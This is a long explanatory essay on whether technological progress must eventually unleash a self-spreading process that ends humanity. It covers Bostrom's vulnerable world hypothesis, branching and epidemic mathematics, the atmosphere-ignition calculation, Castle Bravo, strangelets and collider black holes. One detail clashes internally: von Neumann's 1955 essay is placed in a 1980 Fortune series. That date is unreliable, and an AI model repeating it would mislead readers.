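# Whether technological progress must eventually yield a self-propagating process that destroys humanity

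## The claim and the five assumptions behind it

A self-propagating process spreads without further help once it has begun, because what it produces causes more of the same process. Burning grass lights the grass beside it, for example, and infected people infect others. Most such processes die out long before they have spread across the world. Since the 1940s, scientists and philosophers have asked whether some discovery might start one that continues until it has killed everyone.

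People have proposed several self-propagating processes that might destroy humanity. A nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air. A disturbance in empty space might tip it into a state of lower energy, and the change would spread outward at almost the speed of light (physicists call this vacuum decay). Self-replicating machines might consume the living world to make copies of themselves. An engineered organism might spread among creatures with no resistance to it. AI systems that improve AI might bring on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which each improved system makes the next improvement faster. The claim at issue here is that technological progress, if it continues, must eventually reach one of these processes. This is much stronger than the claim that one of them could happen.

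### The urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the plainest version of the claim in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, a discovery or an invention. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been various shades of gray. A black ball would be "a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People cannot put balls back, because nobody knows how to un-invent anything. So if the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing balls, Bostrom writes, "we will eventually reach it".

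For a literal urn, this follows from arithmetic. Suppose there are N balls and exactly one is black. After n random draws without replacement, the chance that the black ball has been drawn is n/N, which rises steadily and reaches 1 at the last ball. But the urn builds in several assumptions. It holds a finite number of balls, so anyone who keeps drawing will draw them all. The person drawing can't tell a ball's colour beforehand. And drawing the black ball causes the disaster immediately, without anyone having to use it or having a chance to stop its use.

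Real research may lack all of these features, so Bostrom relaxes the metaphor. The balls may have textures that correlate with their colours, so that someone reaching in carefully could get a clue to the colour. Elastic bands may connect some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls out several more. And a crowd of prospectors, rather than a single person, is reaching in at once for "gold and glory, and citations".

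### Five assumptions

Without the urn, the argument rests on five assumptions:

1. Existence: nature permits a process that humans could start and that would kill everyone.
2. Discovery: research reaches it.
3. Release: someone starts it, by accident or on purpose.
4. No defence: nothing stops it in time.
5. Continuation: research lasts long enough for all this to happen.

The same process has to satisfy all five assumptions. Vacuum decay would leave no time for any defence, but nobody knows how to trigger it. A dangerous virus looks far easier to make but also far easier to fight.

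For any one candidate, the chance of extinction is the chance that the process exists, times the chance that research finds it if it exists, times the chance that someone starts it once research has found it, and so on through the five assumptions. If each assumption has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the product is about 59 per cent, which is alarming but far from certain. The product approaches certainty only if every factor is 1 or very close to it. But one successful candidate is enough to destroy humanity, so anyone who wants to show that humanity is safe has to find a weak assumption for each candidate, including those nobody has thought of yet.

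That last clause is why existence is so hard to settle. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), his working notes on Bostrom's paper, Michael Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But someone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the grains. Magnesium burns so hot that it would break down the carbon dioxide and free more oxygen, and the fire would spread across the sands, consuming everything in its path. The idea would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, after which starting the fire would be trivial.

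Nielsen calls such things "recipes for ruin", meaning that they are simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and almost impossible to govern. The magnesium planet shows that a civilization could live with one without suspecting it, but it is not evidence that ours does. Nielsen adds that the laws of physics alone don't determine whether a recipe for ruin exists. For example, whether a given molecule can cause a pandemic also depends on which immune systems exist at the time, so a process might be deadly in one century and harmless in another.

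### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom states the urn metaphor more exactly as the vulnerable world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will sooner or later gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is roughly the present condition, with limited preventive policing, limited global governance, and people of widely varying motives.

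This is much weaker than the claim that progress dooms humanity, most obviously in the size of the disaster. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Today it would mean about 1.2 billion deaths, with about seven billion people left alive.

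Bostrom sets the bar there because the paper's practical question is whether the danger could justify drastic increases in surveillance and global governance, and a disaster far short of extinction might be enough for that. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent blighting of its potential. Even this differs from the death of every human. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers and rejects the simple definition that equates the two.

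The difference matters because extinction is much harder to bring about than a very bad catastrophe. A plague that killed 99.9 per cent of people would leave some eight million survivors, scattered over islands, mountains and ships. For humanity to go extinct, they would have to die too. Bostrom notes that the world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, so roughly eight million people were alive at the start of that period.

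Forecasters also treat the two very differently. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) draws on a tournament in which 170 people debated long-run dangers. Half were subject experts and half were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term predictions. They estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within some five-year period before the end of 2100. The median superforecaster answered 4 per cent and the median expert about 10 per cent, a moderate disagreement. But when Clancy worked out the annual risks that the two groups' answers implied, the experts' figure was 20 times the superforecasters' for mortality and 140 times for extinction. The groups differed this much even though they had spent dozens of hours on the questions and read one another's arguments. Apparently there is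 no agreed way to scale a forecast of mass death up to a forecast of extinction.

The hypothesis also depends on how people govern the world. Bostrom states that it does not imply doom, because a vulnerable civilization could leave the semi-anarchic default condition and survive. A claim that destruction is inevitable, however, would have to hold under every political arrangement that people might ever adopt.

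Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even with governance as weak as it is now. Nielsen regards the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum.

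If continued progress must kill everyone, then the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but the reverse does not follow. The hypothesis could be true even if progress kills a billion people and then stops, or if better institutions prevent the disaster altogether. Evidence for the hypothesis is therefore at best partial evidence that progress must kill everyone.

### From von Neumann to Joy

The worry is much older than the urn. The Free Press recounts that *Fortune* magazine ran a series on the "fabulous future" of America in 1980, and that one article was less cheerful than the rest. In that article, *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued that the industrial revolution had always relied on room to expand for its safety. Each increase in technological power had spread over a wider area and a larger political unit, which absorbed the strain. By the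 middle of the twentieth century, he argued, the effects of technology were approaching the size of the Earth, and there was no room left to expand.

Von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?* makes a case for the fifth assumption, continuation, concluding that "for progress there is no cure." He had in mind nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate, neither of which is a self-propagating process in the sense used here. He argued that the danger comes from technological power as such, rather than from any particular perverse invention, because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. He thought that military secrecy holds for perhaps half a decade, and that a lasting ban would need a worldwide authority so effective that its existence would mean people had already solved their international problems.

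Yet von Neumann ends the essay hopefully, writing that humanity has been through similar tests before and seems to have "a congenital ability to come through". This is his weakest step, because the earlier tests took place while there was still room to expand, and he argues in the rest of the essay that no room is left. The case against prohibition is stronger, although Clancy points out that even a delay of several years could help a great deal if protective technology arrives in the meantime.

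Self-propagation became central to the discussion when Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, singled it out as what sets genetics, nanotechnology and robotics apart from nuclear weapons, because one robot can become many while a bomb explodes only once. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had spent decades working on networks, where runaway copying was a familiar nuisance that at worst disabled a machine or brought down a network. Engineered organisms and self-copying robots would instead do their damage in the physical world.

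Joy thought the second difference was that small groups would be able to use the new technologies to cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. He expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, without rare materials or large facilities. Companies were also developing them for profit, which made them harder to confine to government laboratories.

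Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research, a remedy von Neumann had dismissed. The precedent was the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons development, which preceded the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Joy did not think the outcome was settled. The essay cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of making it through. Both estimates are alarming, but they leave a good deal of room for survival.

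### Why one release can be enough

Two of Bostrom's examples show what self-propagation changes. In the first, almost anyone can build a bomb that destroys a city, but ending civilization would take hundreds of people, each attacking a different city. In the second, a semi-skilled team of five can make a biological agent in a year, and a single release is enough to kill billions. Although the agent is much harder to make than the bomb, Bostrom expects that it would probably destroy civilization within a few years in a world governed like the present one.

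Suppose the police stop 99 of a hundred attempted attacks. If the attacks use bombs, the world loses one city instead of a hundred, but if they use a process that spreads by itself, the one that succeeds may do as much harm as all hundred would have done. Self-propagation also makes the third assumption, release, much easier to satisfy, because one accident or malicious act is enough. It could also turn a catastrophe into extinction, since the process could reach remote survivors whom no bomber would bother to look for, although a real process might run out of fuel or victims first.

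### Possible, likely, inevitable

People who argue about these dangers easily confuse three words that require different evidence. Possibility concerns whether a mechanism could work. One working example or a sound calculation would establish it, and only a barrier in physics or biology that no ingenuity can get around would rule it out.

The Earth's long survival is decent evidence that such a process is unlikely to arise by accident in nature, but much weaker evidence that research can't find one. People often argue that if such a process were possible, it would have happened by now. Nielsen discusses the case of ice-nine, the form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes the oceans. If water could easily fall into such a state, it would have done so by chance during the Earth's history, and nobody would be here to wonder about it. Nielsen finds this argument reasonable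 in some respects. However, water molecules have an astronomical number of possible arrangements, and billions of years of random motion have tried only an infinitesimal fraction of them. An adversary who understood water deeply would not search at random.

A claim about likelihood should include rates and a deadline. People can check "four per cent by 2100" against accident records, the number of capable laboratories and the history of attempted attacks, but they can't check "quite likely, eventually" in the same way. There can be no record of human extinction, so every estimate relies on smaller disasters and on judgement. The gap between the superforecasters' estimates and the experts' gives some idea of how much judgements can vary.

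The claim that disaster is inevitable sets no deadline. A disaster a million years away would satisfy it, so a low forecast for this century does not refute the claim, and a high one does not establish it. Establishing it requires an argument that every way of avoiding the disaster eventually fails, whatever people do. Von Neumann's case against prohibition tries to rule out one of these ways, which is deciding to stop. Bostrom has conjectured elsewhere that if research never effectively ceases, it will obtain every important basic capability that technology could give. This would rule out another, which is that nobody ever discovers the destructive technology. Neither argument addresses the fourth assumption. A defence that kept working would make the claim false even if there were many destructive technologies to discover.

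## What makes a process spread by itself, and what stops it

Neutrons in uranium, influenza in a city and bacteria in broth all multiply by the same arithmetic. Each unit (a neutron, an infection or a cell) causes some number of new units, and the average is called the reproduction number, R. If R stays the same, one unit leads on average to Rⁿ units after n generations. After 50 generations, a thousand units shrink to about five if R is 0.9 and grow to about 117,000 if R is 1.1.

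The threshold is therefore R = 1. A process below it can still do harm, since at R = 0.9 each starting unit leads to nine more on average before the line dies out. But the total harm stays proportional to the number of starting units, and someone has to keep supplying them. Above the threshold, the process grows exponentially until it runs short of something it needs.

### The first chain reaction

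Physicists first achieved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942, after three years of work. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom usually releases two or three more neutrons, each of which may split another atom, though many never do. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), impurities capture some neutrons and others escape from the material, so nobody knew in advance whether the reproduction number (written k) could exceed 1.

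Purer materials helped, and so did size. Neutrons arise throughout the volume of a pile of uranium but escape only through its surface. As the pile grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, and a smaller share of the neutrons gets away. Below a certain critical size, the same materials can't sustain a reaction at all. (A bubble of lower-energy vacuum would also have to exceed a critical size before it could grow, again because of a contest between volume and surface.)

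Enrico Fermi's team stacked graphite and uranium in a Chicago squash court, layer by layer, until the pile passed that size. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American account of the bomb project, puts k at about 1.0006 with every neutron absorber removed, so 10,000 neutrons led to 10,006 in the next generation, and their number took more than a thousand generations to double. Inserting any one of the team's cadmium absorber strips was enough to bring the pile below the threshold. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* records that the first run produced about half a watt and lasted 28 minutes, until Fermi ordered a control rod back in.

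The speed of such a process depends on how long a generation lasts as well as on R. Smyth reports that with the last strip one centimetre past the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double. It grew this slowly because a small percentage of the neutrons emerge late, some of them minutes after the atom has split, which lengthens the average generation. In a bomb, the immediate neutrons alone are enough to make the reaction grow, so it grows far too quickly for anyone to stop it by inserting a cadmium strip.

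### Why a start can fizzle

Since R is an average, a process above the threshold can still die out by chance, for example if the first infected person stays at home. *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* (Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate the probability of this with a branching process, a model in which each unit independently causes a random number of new ones.

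Let q be the chance that the line from a single unit eventually dies out. This happens if the unit causes no new units. It also happens if the unit causes one and that one's line dies out, which has chance q, or if it causes two and both lines die out, which has chance q², and so on. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of causing zero, one and two new units, then

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + …

In the simplest version, new units arise at random at a steady average rate, and the sum becomes q = exp(−R(1 − q)). When R is 1 or less, the only solution is q = 1, so the line is certain to die out. At R = 2, q is about 0.20, so a line started by a single unit dies out about 20 per cent of the time. In two-thirds of those cases, the first unit produces no others. But the chance that five independent lines all die out is about 1 in 2,900.

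Real diseases often spread much more unevenly. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission*, a modelling study of early outbreaks outside China, suggests that about 10 per cent of infected people may have caused 80 per cent of the transmission. With R = 2 and that much unevenness, a single introduction would die out about 89 per cent of the time, and ten introductions would all die out nearly a third of the time. So a run of harmless releases is weak evidence that a process lies below the threshold.

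### Ninety-nine doublings

Once growth has taken hold, it can look slow for a long time. Suppose a bacterium weighs a picogram (a trillionth of a gram) and divides every 20 minutes. The living world holds about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, the figure *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* uses. The bacterium's descendants would reach that mass after about 99 doublings, or 33 hours. The starting weight hardly matters. Typical bacteria weigh about a thousandth of a picogram according to *The sizes of life*, and starting there would add ten doublings, or a little over three hours.

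After a full day the colony would weigh about 4,700 tonnes, which is trivial on the scale of the planet. Nine hours later it would weigh as much as all living things, with half of that weight added in the last 20 minutes. Eleven hours after that, it would in theory weigh as much as the Earth.

Bacteria have had billions of years to do this and never have. All bacterial species together hold about 70 of the 550 billion tonnes, according to a table in *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2*.

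Food is the most obvious obstacle. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of the carbon in living things, most of it in wood, which few microbes can digest, and those only slowly. Even if all living matter were edible, a bacterium could not turn all of it into copies of itself, because it burns part of what it eats.

Heat would stop the colony too. Organic matter stores roughly 40 kilojoules per gram of carbon, so during its last doubling the colony would have to process chemical energy about 50 times as fast as sunlight delivers energy to the Earth. Even if only a tenth of that energy turned into heat, the colony would give off heat five times as fast as the Earth receives energy from the sun.

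Transport also limits how fast a process can spread. A solid ball of cells that doubles in volume every 20 minutes doubles in radius every hour, so a ball one kilometre in radius would have to push its edge outward by another kilometre in the next hour. In practice, the cells in the middle starve and only those near the edge keep dividing. If the edge advances at a steady speed, the volume grows with the cube of time, which is far slower than exponential growth. Wind and water can scatter cells to fresh food, but carrying them around the world takes days or weeks.

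Finally, other organisms eat bacteria, and viruses kill them. These predators and viruses multiply when bacteria become common. This limit could fail for an organism that nothing recognises as food. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that scientists who called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, which are built from mirror-image molecules, thought these bacteria would probably resist predation.

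### Where an epidemic stops

An epidemic runs short of people to infect. A standard equation predicts how many it will have reached by then, and *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives it in a few steps. Suppose that a share z of N people eventually catch the disease. Each of them passes it on R times on average, counting the times it lands on someone who is already immune. That makes RzN transmissions in all, or Rz for the average member of the population. If the transmissions land at random, the chance of receiving none is exp(−Rz). But the people who receive none are exactly the people who escape, so

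z = 1 − exp(−Rz).

We can solve this for R = 2 by putting z = 1 into the right-hand side, then putting each result back in. The first three results are 0.86, 0.82 and 0.81, and later ones settle at about 0.80.

| R | Share infected | People who escape, out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 3.4 billion |
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 490 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 57 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 370,000 |

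The epidemic ends before everyone is infected because more and more transmissions reach people who are already immune. At R = 2, once half the population is immune, half of all transmissions have no effect and each infected person causes only one new infection on average. The outbreak then shrinks, but people who are still infectious raise the total ever infected from 50 per cent of the population to 80. The chance of take-off in the simple branching model is also 80 per cent because, as Boudreau and colleagues explain, if infection can pass either way along every contact, a person is as likely to start a large outbreak as to be caught in one.

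The equation doesn't rule out universal infection. At an R of about 23, the expected number of people who escape infection falls below one. Among the six diseases examined in *Beyond $R_0$* (Hébert-Dufresne, Althouse and colleagues, 2020), the highest estimate was much lower, at 3.19 for smallpox.

Most of the assumptions behind these numbers make an epidemic look bigger than it would be. One is that everyone is equally susceptible. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the worst case for a given average susceptibility. When susceptibility varies, the most susceptible people tend to catch the disease early, and those who remain are harder to infect. The proof doesn't cover differences in how infectious people are.

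Another assumption is that people mix evenly, so that a villager in the Andes is as likely as a Londoner to meet an infected Londoner. For influenza in Baltimore in 1918, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues list an R of 1.77, from which the equation predicts that about 72 per cent of people would be infected. The reported share was 40 per cent. They found that the equation overpredicted the infected share for all six diseases, although the estimates of R and of the infected share did not always come from the same population.

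Uneven mixing can have the opposite effect near the threshold, however. Suppose nine people in ten would each make 0.5 infectious contacts, and the tenth would make four. The average is 0.85, below the threshold of one. *Bounds on $R_0$ and final epidemic size* (Bizzotto, Ball and Britton, 2026) proves that if contacts are symmetric and people differ only in their contacts, R is at least the root mean square of these numbers, which here is 1.35. This is because well-connected people tend to be infected more often and then infect more people. A disease can therefore spread through a population even when the average is below one, though it may reach fewer people in the end.

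The equation also leaves out changes in behaviour. If people take precautions as a disease becomes common, someone infected early is more likely to pass it on than someone infected late. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* points out that the usual derivation of the equation then no longer works. Precautions lower the total number of people infected, but panic could raise it if people flee an infected city and take the disease with them.

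For extinction, the equation's most important assumption is that nobody dies. *Mathematical epidemiology* gives the equation for a population of constant size, in which infected people spend some of their contacts on people who have recovered and are immune. A disease that killed everyone it infected would leave no recovered people. If the living kept meeting as many other living people as before, then for any R above 1 the ratio of infected to uninfected people would keep rising, and in the model nobody would escape. Real survivors scattered across a continent would stop meeting one another long before that, so distance would protect them rather than immunity.

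### Four questions for every candidate

Reactors, bacteria and epidemics suggest four questions to ask of any process that might destroy humanity:

1. Does it have a threshold that people could cross?
2. What is its fuel?
3. What limits its speed?
4. Does it reach the last survivors?

To spread by itself in the open world, a process needs an R above 1 there, and a microbe that thrives in broth may have an R well below 1 in soil. Once a process passes that threshold, the fuel supply limits how far it can go. The reaction in Fermi's pile could not spread beyond some 40 tons of carefully arranged uranium and uranium oxide. On Nielsen's magnesium planet, the ground itself was fuel. The supply of energy and usable materials would limit self-replicating machines. In AI research, the scarce input might be computing power or good ideas, and growth would depend on whether each improvement makes the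 next one easier or harder to find.

Speed determines whether anyone can respond. Going from one infected person to 8.2 billion takes 33 doublings. That is about 100 days if the number doubles every three days, but only 11 hours if it doubles every 20 minutes. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) argues that a danger that grows through many moderate steps usually gives people more chances to intervene than one that arrives at full size, and that acting early helps most. It makes exceptions for processes that are too fast to interrupt and those that people fail to notice, such as an infection with a long incubation period.

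The last requirement is the hardest to meet for anything that spreads from person to person. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that such a process would have to reach people in disaster shelters, submarines and isolated communities. A fire or an epidemic usually weakens as it runs short of fuel or people to infect, because the gaps between them widen until R drops below 1. An intelligent adversary could instead search harder as fewer survivors remained. Vacuum decay would leave no refuge in the path of its expanding bubble.

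A process can also kill people it never reaches. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that a catastrophe could cause extinction by leaving the remaining humans unable to feed themselves or reproduce, so an organism that destroyed crops everywhere might cause extinction without infecting anyone. Its spread would not slow as people died, because it would spread through crops rather than people.

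## Burning the atmosphere, strange matter and black holes

In July 1942, five months before Fermi's pile first ran, physicists planning the atomic bomb met in Berkeley. Edward Teller suggested there that a bomb could heat the air until nitrogen nuclei fused. Their fusion would release more heat and ignite the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

Hans Bethe estimated that the chance of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was very low. But according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Robert Oppenheimer took the worry seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. They met at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the atmosphere would not ignite. When the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in July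 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation a year after the test in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). For each temperature, they compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy to radiation. If the gains exceeded the losses, the air could keep itself hot and the reaction might spread. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It works like the inverse of a reproduction number, since the reaction dies out as long as the ratio stays above 1.

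To estimate the energy gains, they treated nitrogen as the fuel, because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). They assumed that every fusion releases this much, and that nuclei energetic enough to overcome their electrical repulsion fuse whenever they touch. Where they were unsure, they aimed to exaggerate the danger.

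The losses come mainly from electrons. Hot nuclei collide with electrons and transfer some energy to them. The electrons then emit X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape without heating the air nearby.

The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety factor was lowest, at about 1.6, just above 10 MeV, which is more than a hundred billion degrees. That margin is thin, but Wiescher and Langanke estimate that the air around a real explosion reaches only a few million degrees, less than a ten-thousandth of that temperature. At a few million degrees, nitrogen nuclei rarely get close enough to fuse.

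The hot region would also have to be large. The helium nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so a smaller fireball would lose much of its energy through its surface. To heat a ball of that radius to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to fission about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. In a larger fireball, the X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy.

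The report ends less confidently than this suggests. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the report left open a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way. It also called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

In the 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured how readily nitrogen fuses, using an accelerator it had built for the purpose. Alexander Zucker and other experimenters, who had not been told directly why the measurements mattered, found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the Trinity bomb, without igniting the atmosphere.

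In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory worked out the conditions a planet would need for such a fire, and concluded that no explosion could start one in the Earth's air or oceans. An ocean with 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as ours could burn, but igniting it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb. The physicists at Trinity had reached the right answer, though their evidence was weaker than it should have been. The burning atmosphere therefore fails the first of the five assumptions, existence, by a wide margin.

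The risk they would have accepted is less clear. In an interview published in 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that might have produced this number. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Bethe thought the analysis ruled the fire out and gave no basis for any probability. As far as Kent knows, Compton never publicly corrected the interview, so he may have considered three in a million an acceptable risk in wartime.

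### Castle Bravo

Eight years after LA-602, American bomb designers made a serious mistake in a similar calculation. They expected the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) attributes the error to a reaction the designers had left out of their model, although they understood the underlying physics. They had counted on the bomb's lithium-6 to supply fusion fuel and treated its lithium-7 as inert, but the lithium-7 contributed most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

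The Castle Bravo error is a worrying precedent, because a missing reaction could also have undermined the argument about the atmosphere. An error that large would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6. But the factor falls that low only at temperatures above those bombs reach, and the error would not have closed that gap. Castle Bravo's designers were also trying to predict the yield, so an omission could easily make their estimate too low. LA-602 deliberately overstated the fusion rate, which left room for some mistakes.

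### Strange matter

In 1999 people feared that a particle accelerator, rather than a bomb, might cause a catastrophe. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider controversies, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied in print to fears that RHIC might make black holes. He dismissed those fears but added that the machine might produce "strangelets". He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press reported the idea anyway.

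A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in protons and neutrons. Quarks of one kind can't all occupy the same low-energy state, so when many are packed together, some must occupy higher-energy states. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) explains that if some of them turned into strange quarks, they could drop into lower states. Strange quarks are heavier, so producing them takes energy, but at high enough density the energy saved might be greater. In 1984 physicists including Edward Witten proposed that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei.

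If so, a strangelet could convert any nucleus it absorbed, and the danger would depend on its electric charge. A positive strangelet would be harmless because it would repel nuclei, which are also positive. A negative one would attract nuclei, grow by absorbing them, and could eventually convert the whole Earth.

Kent lists what a disaster at RHIC would require. Stable strange matter would have to exist, some of it would have to be negatively charged, and RHIC's collisions would have to produce negative strangelets, even though such violent collisions tend to break things apart. A strangelet would then have to survive slowing down in the surrounding matter and fuse with nuclei in a runaway reaction. Kent sharply criticizes how physicists presented the risk, but says the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions are generally considered convincing. If all three arguments were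 wrong, he thinks the remaining steps would be plausible.

Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss, to review the danger. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded every mechanism they had considered. Searches at two earlier accelerators, one at Brookhaven and one at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had found no strangelets.

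### The cosmic-ray argument

The review's second argument relied less on theory. Cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than any accelerator can supply. If collisions like those in RHIC could start a process that consumes a planet, they should have done so long ago. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used the same argument in 1983 against the fear that a collider might set off vacuum decay.

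A cosmic ray needs far more energy than a collider's beams to produce an equivalent collision. When two equal beams meet head-on, all their energy is available to make new particles, but when a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. A cosmic-ray proton hitting a proton at rest matches a proton collider of total energy E only if its own energy is about E²/2m, where m is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was designed for 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), so a cosmic ray would need about 100,000 TeV to match it. The most energetic cosmic ray on record carried about 300 million TeV.

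The forward motion is also the main weakness of the argument from the Moon's survival. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray on the Moon would move at close to the speed of light and might break up or pass straight through, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

In 1999, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz estimated the risk from strangelets by considering cosmic rays that collide in open space. If dangerous strangelets could form, some of these collisions would produce slow ones, or ones that the galaxy's magnetic fields would slow down. Forming stars would sweep up these strangelets, which would then destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Since supernovae are rare, dangerous strangelets must be rarer still. The three physicists concluded that the risk from ten years of RHIC was at most about one in 50 million. Jaffe's group derived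 bounds from the survival of the Moon, ranging from one in 100,000 to one in 50 billion, depending on how pessimistic their assumptions were.

Kent objects that these numbers are not small when everyone's life is at stake. In a world of six billion people, a risk of one in 100,000 means 60,000 expected deaths, and even one in 50 million means 120. He estimates that matching established policy on radiation hazards would require a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if we place no value on future generations. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the revised version dropped such remarks and based its case on theory.

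Kent also stresses that these figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. A bound of one in 100,000 means that a larger risk would probably have left traces that astronomers don't see. The true risk could be far smaller, or zero. His criticism shows that the astronomical evidence alone gave too little reassurance, but it doesn't show that RHIC was dangerous.

### Stable black holes

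By the time the LHC was ready in 2008, most of the public concern was about black holes. Ordinary gravity is much too weak for a collider to make one. But in some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity becomes strong at very short distances, and colliding protons might form a microscopic black hole. Physicists expected any such hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. Some of them proposed using the LHC to test whether Hawking radiation exists, and critics reasonably asked whether the collider's safety should depend on the answer.

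Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered the critics in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). As Ord and colleagues summarise it, the paper first argues that rapid decay follows from several different physical theories, so the conclusion would hold even if one of them were wrong. If black holes were stable, electrically charged ones would interact strongly with matter, and cosmic rays would have left some trapped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago. Only neutral ones could pass through the Earth unnoticed when produced by cosmic rays but still be dangerous when produced by a collider. To be dangerous, stable black holes would therefore have to lose their charge quickly, and the physics that allowed this would probably make them evaporate too.

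The longest part of the paper covers how fast stable, neutral black holes would grow if they existed anyway. If the extra dimensions alter gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth will otherwise last. In theories where it could grow faster, it would also grow fast inside white dwarfs and neutron stars. These dense remnants of dead stars would stop even a fast-moving black hole made by a cosmic ray. Astronomers see many that are much older than they could be if black holes were consuming them.

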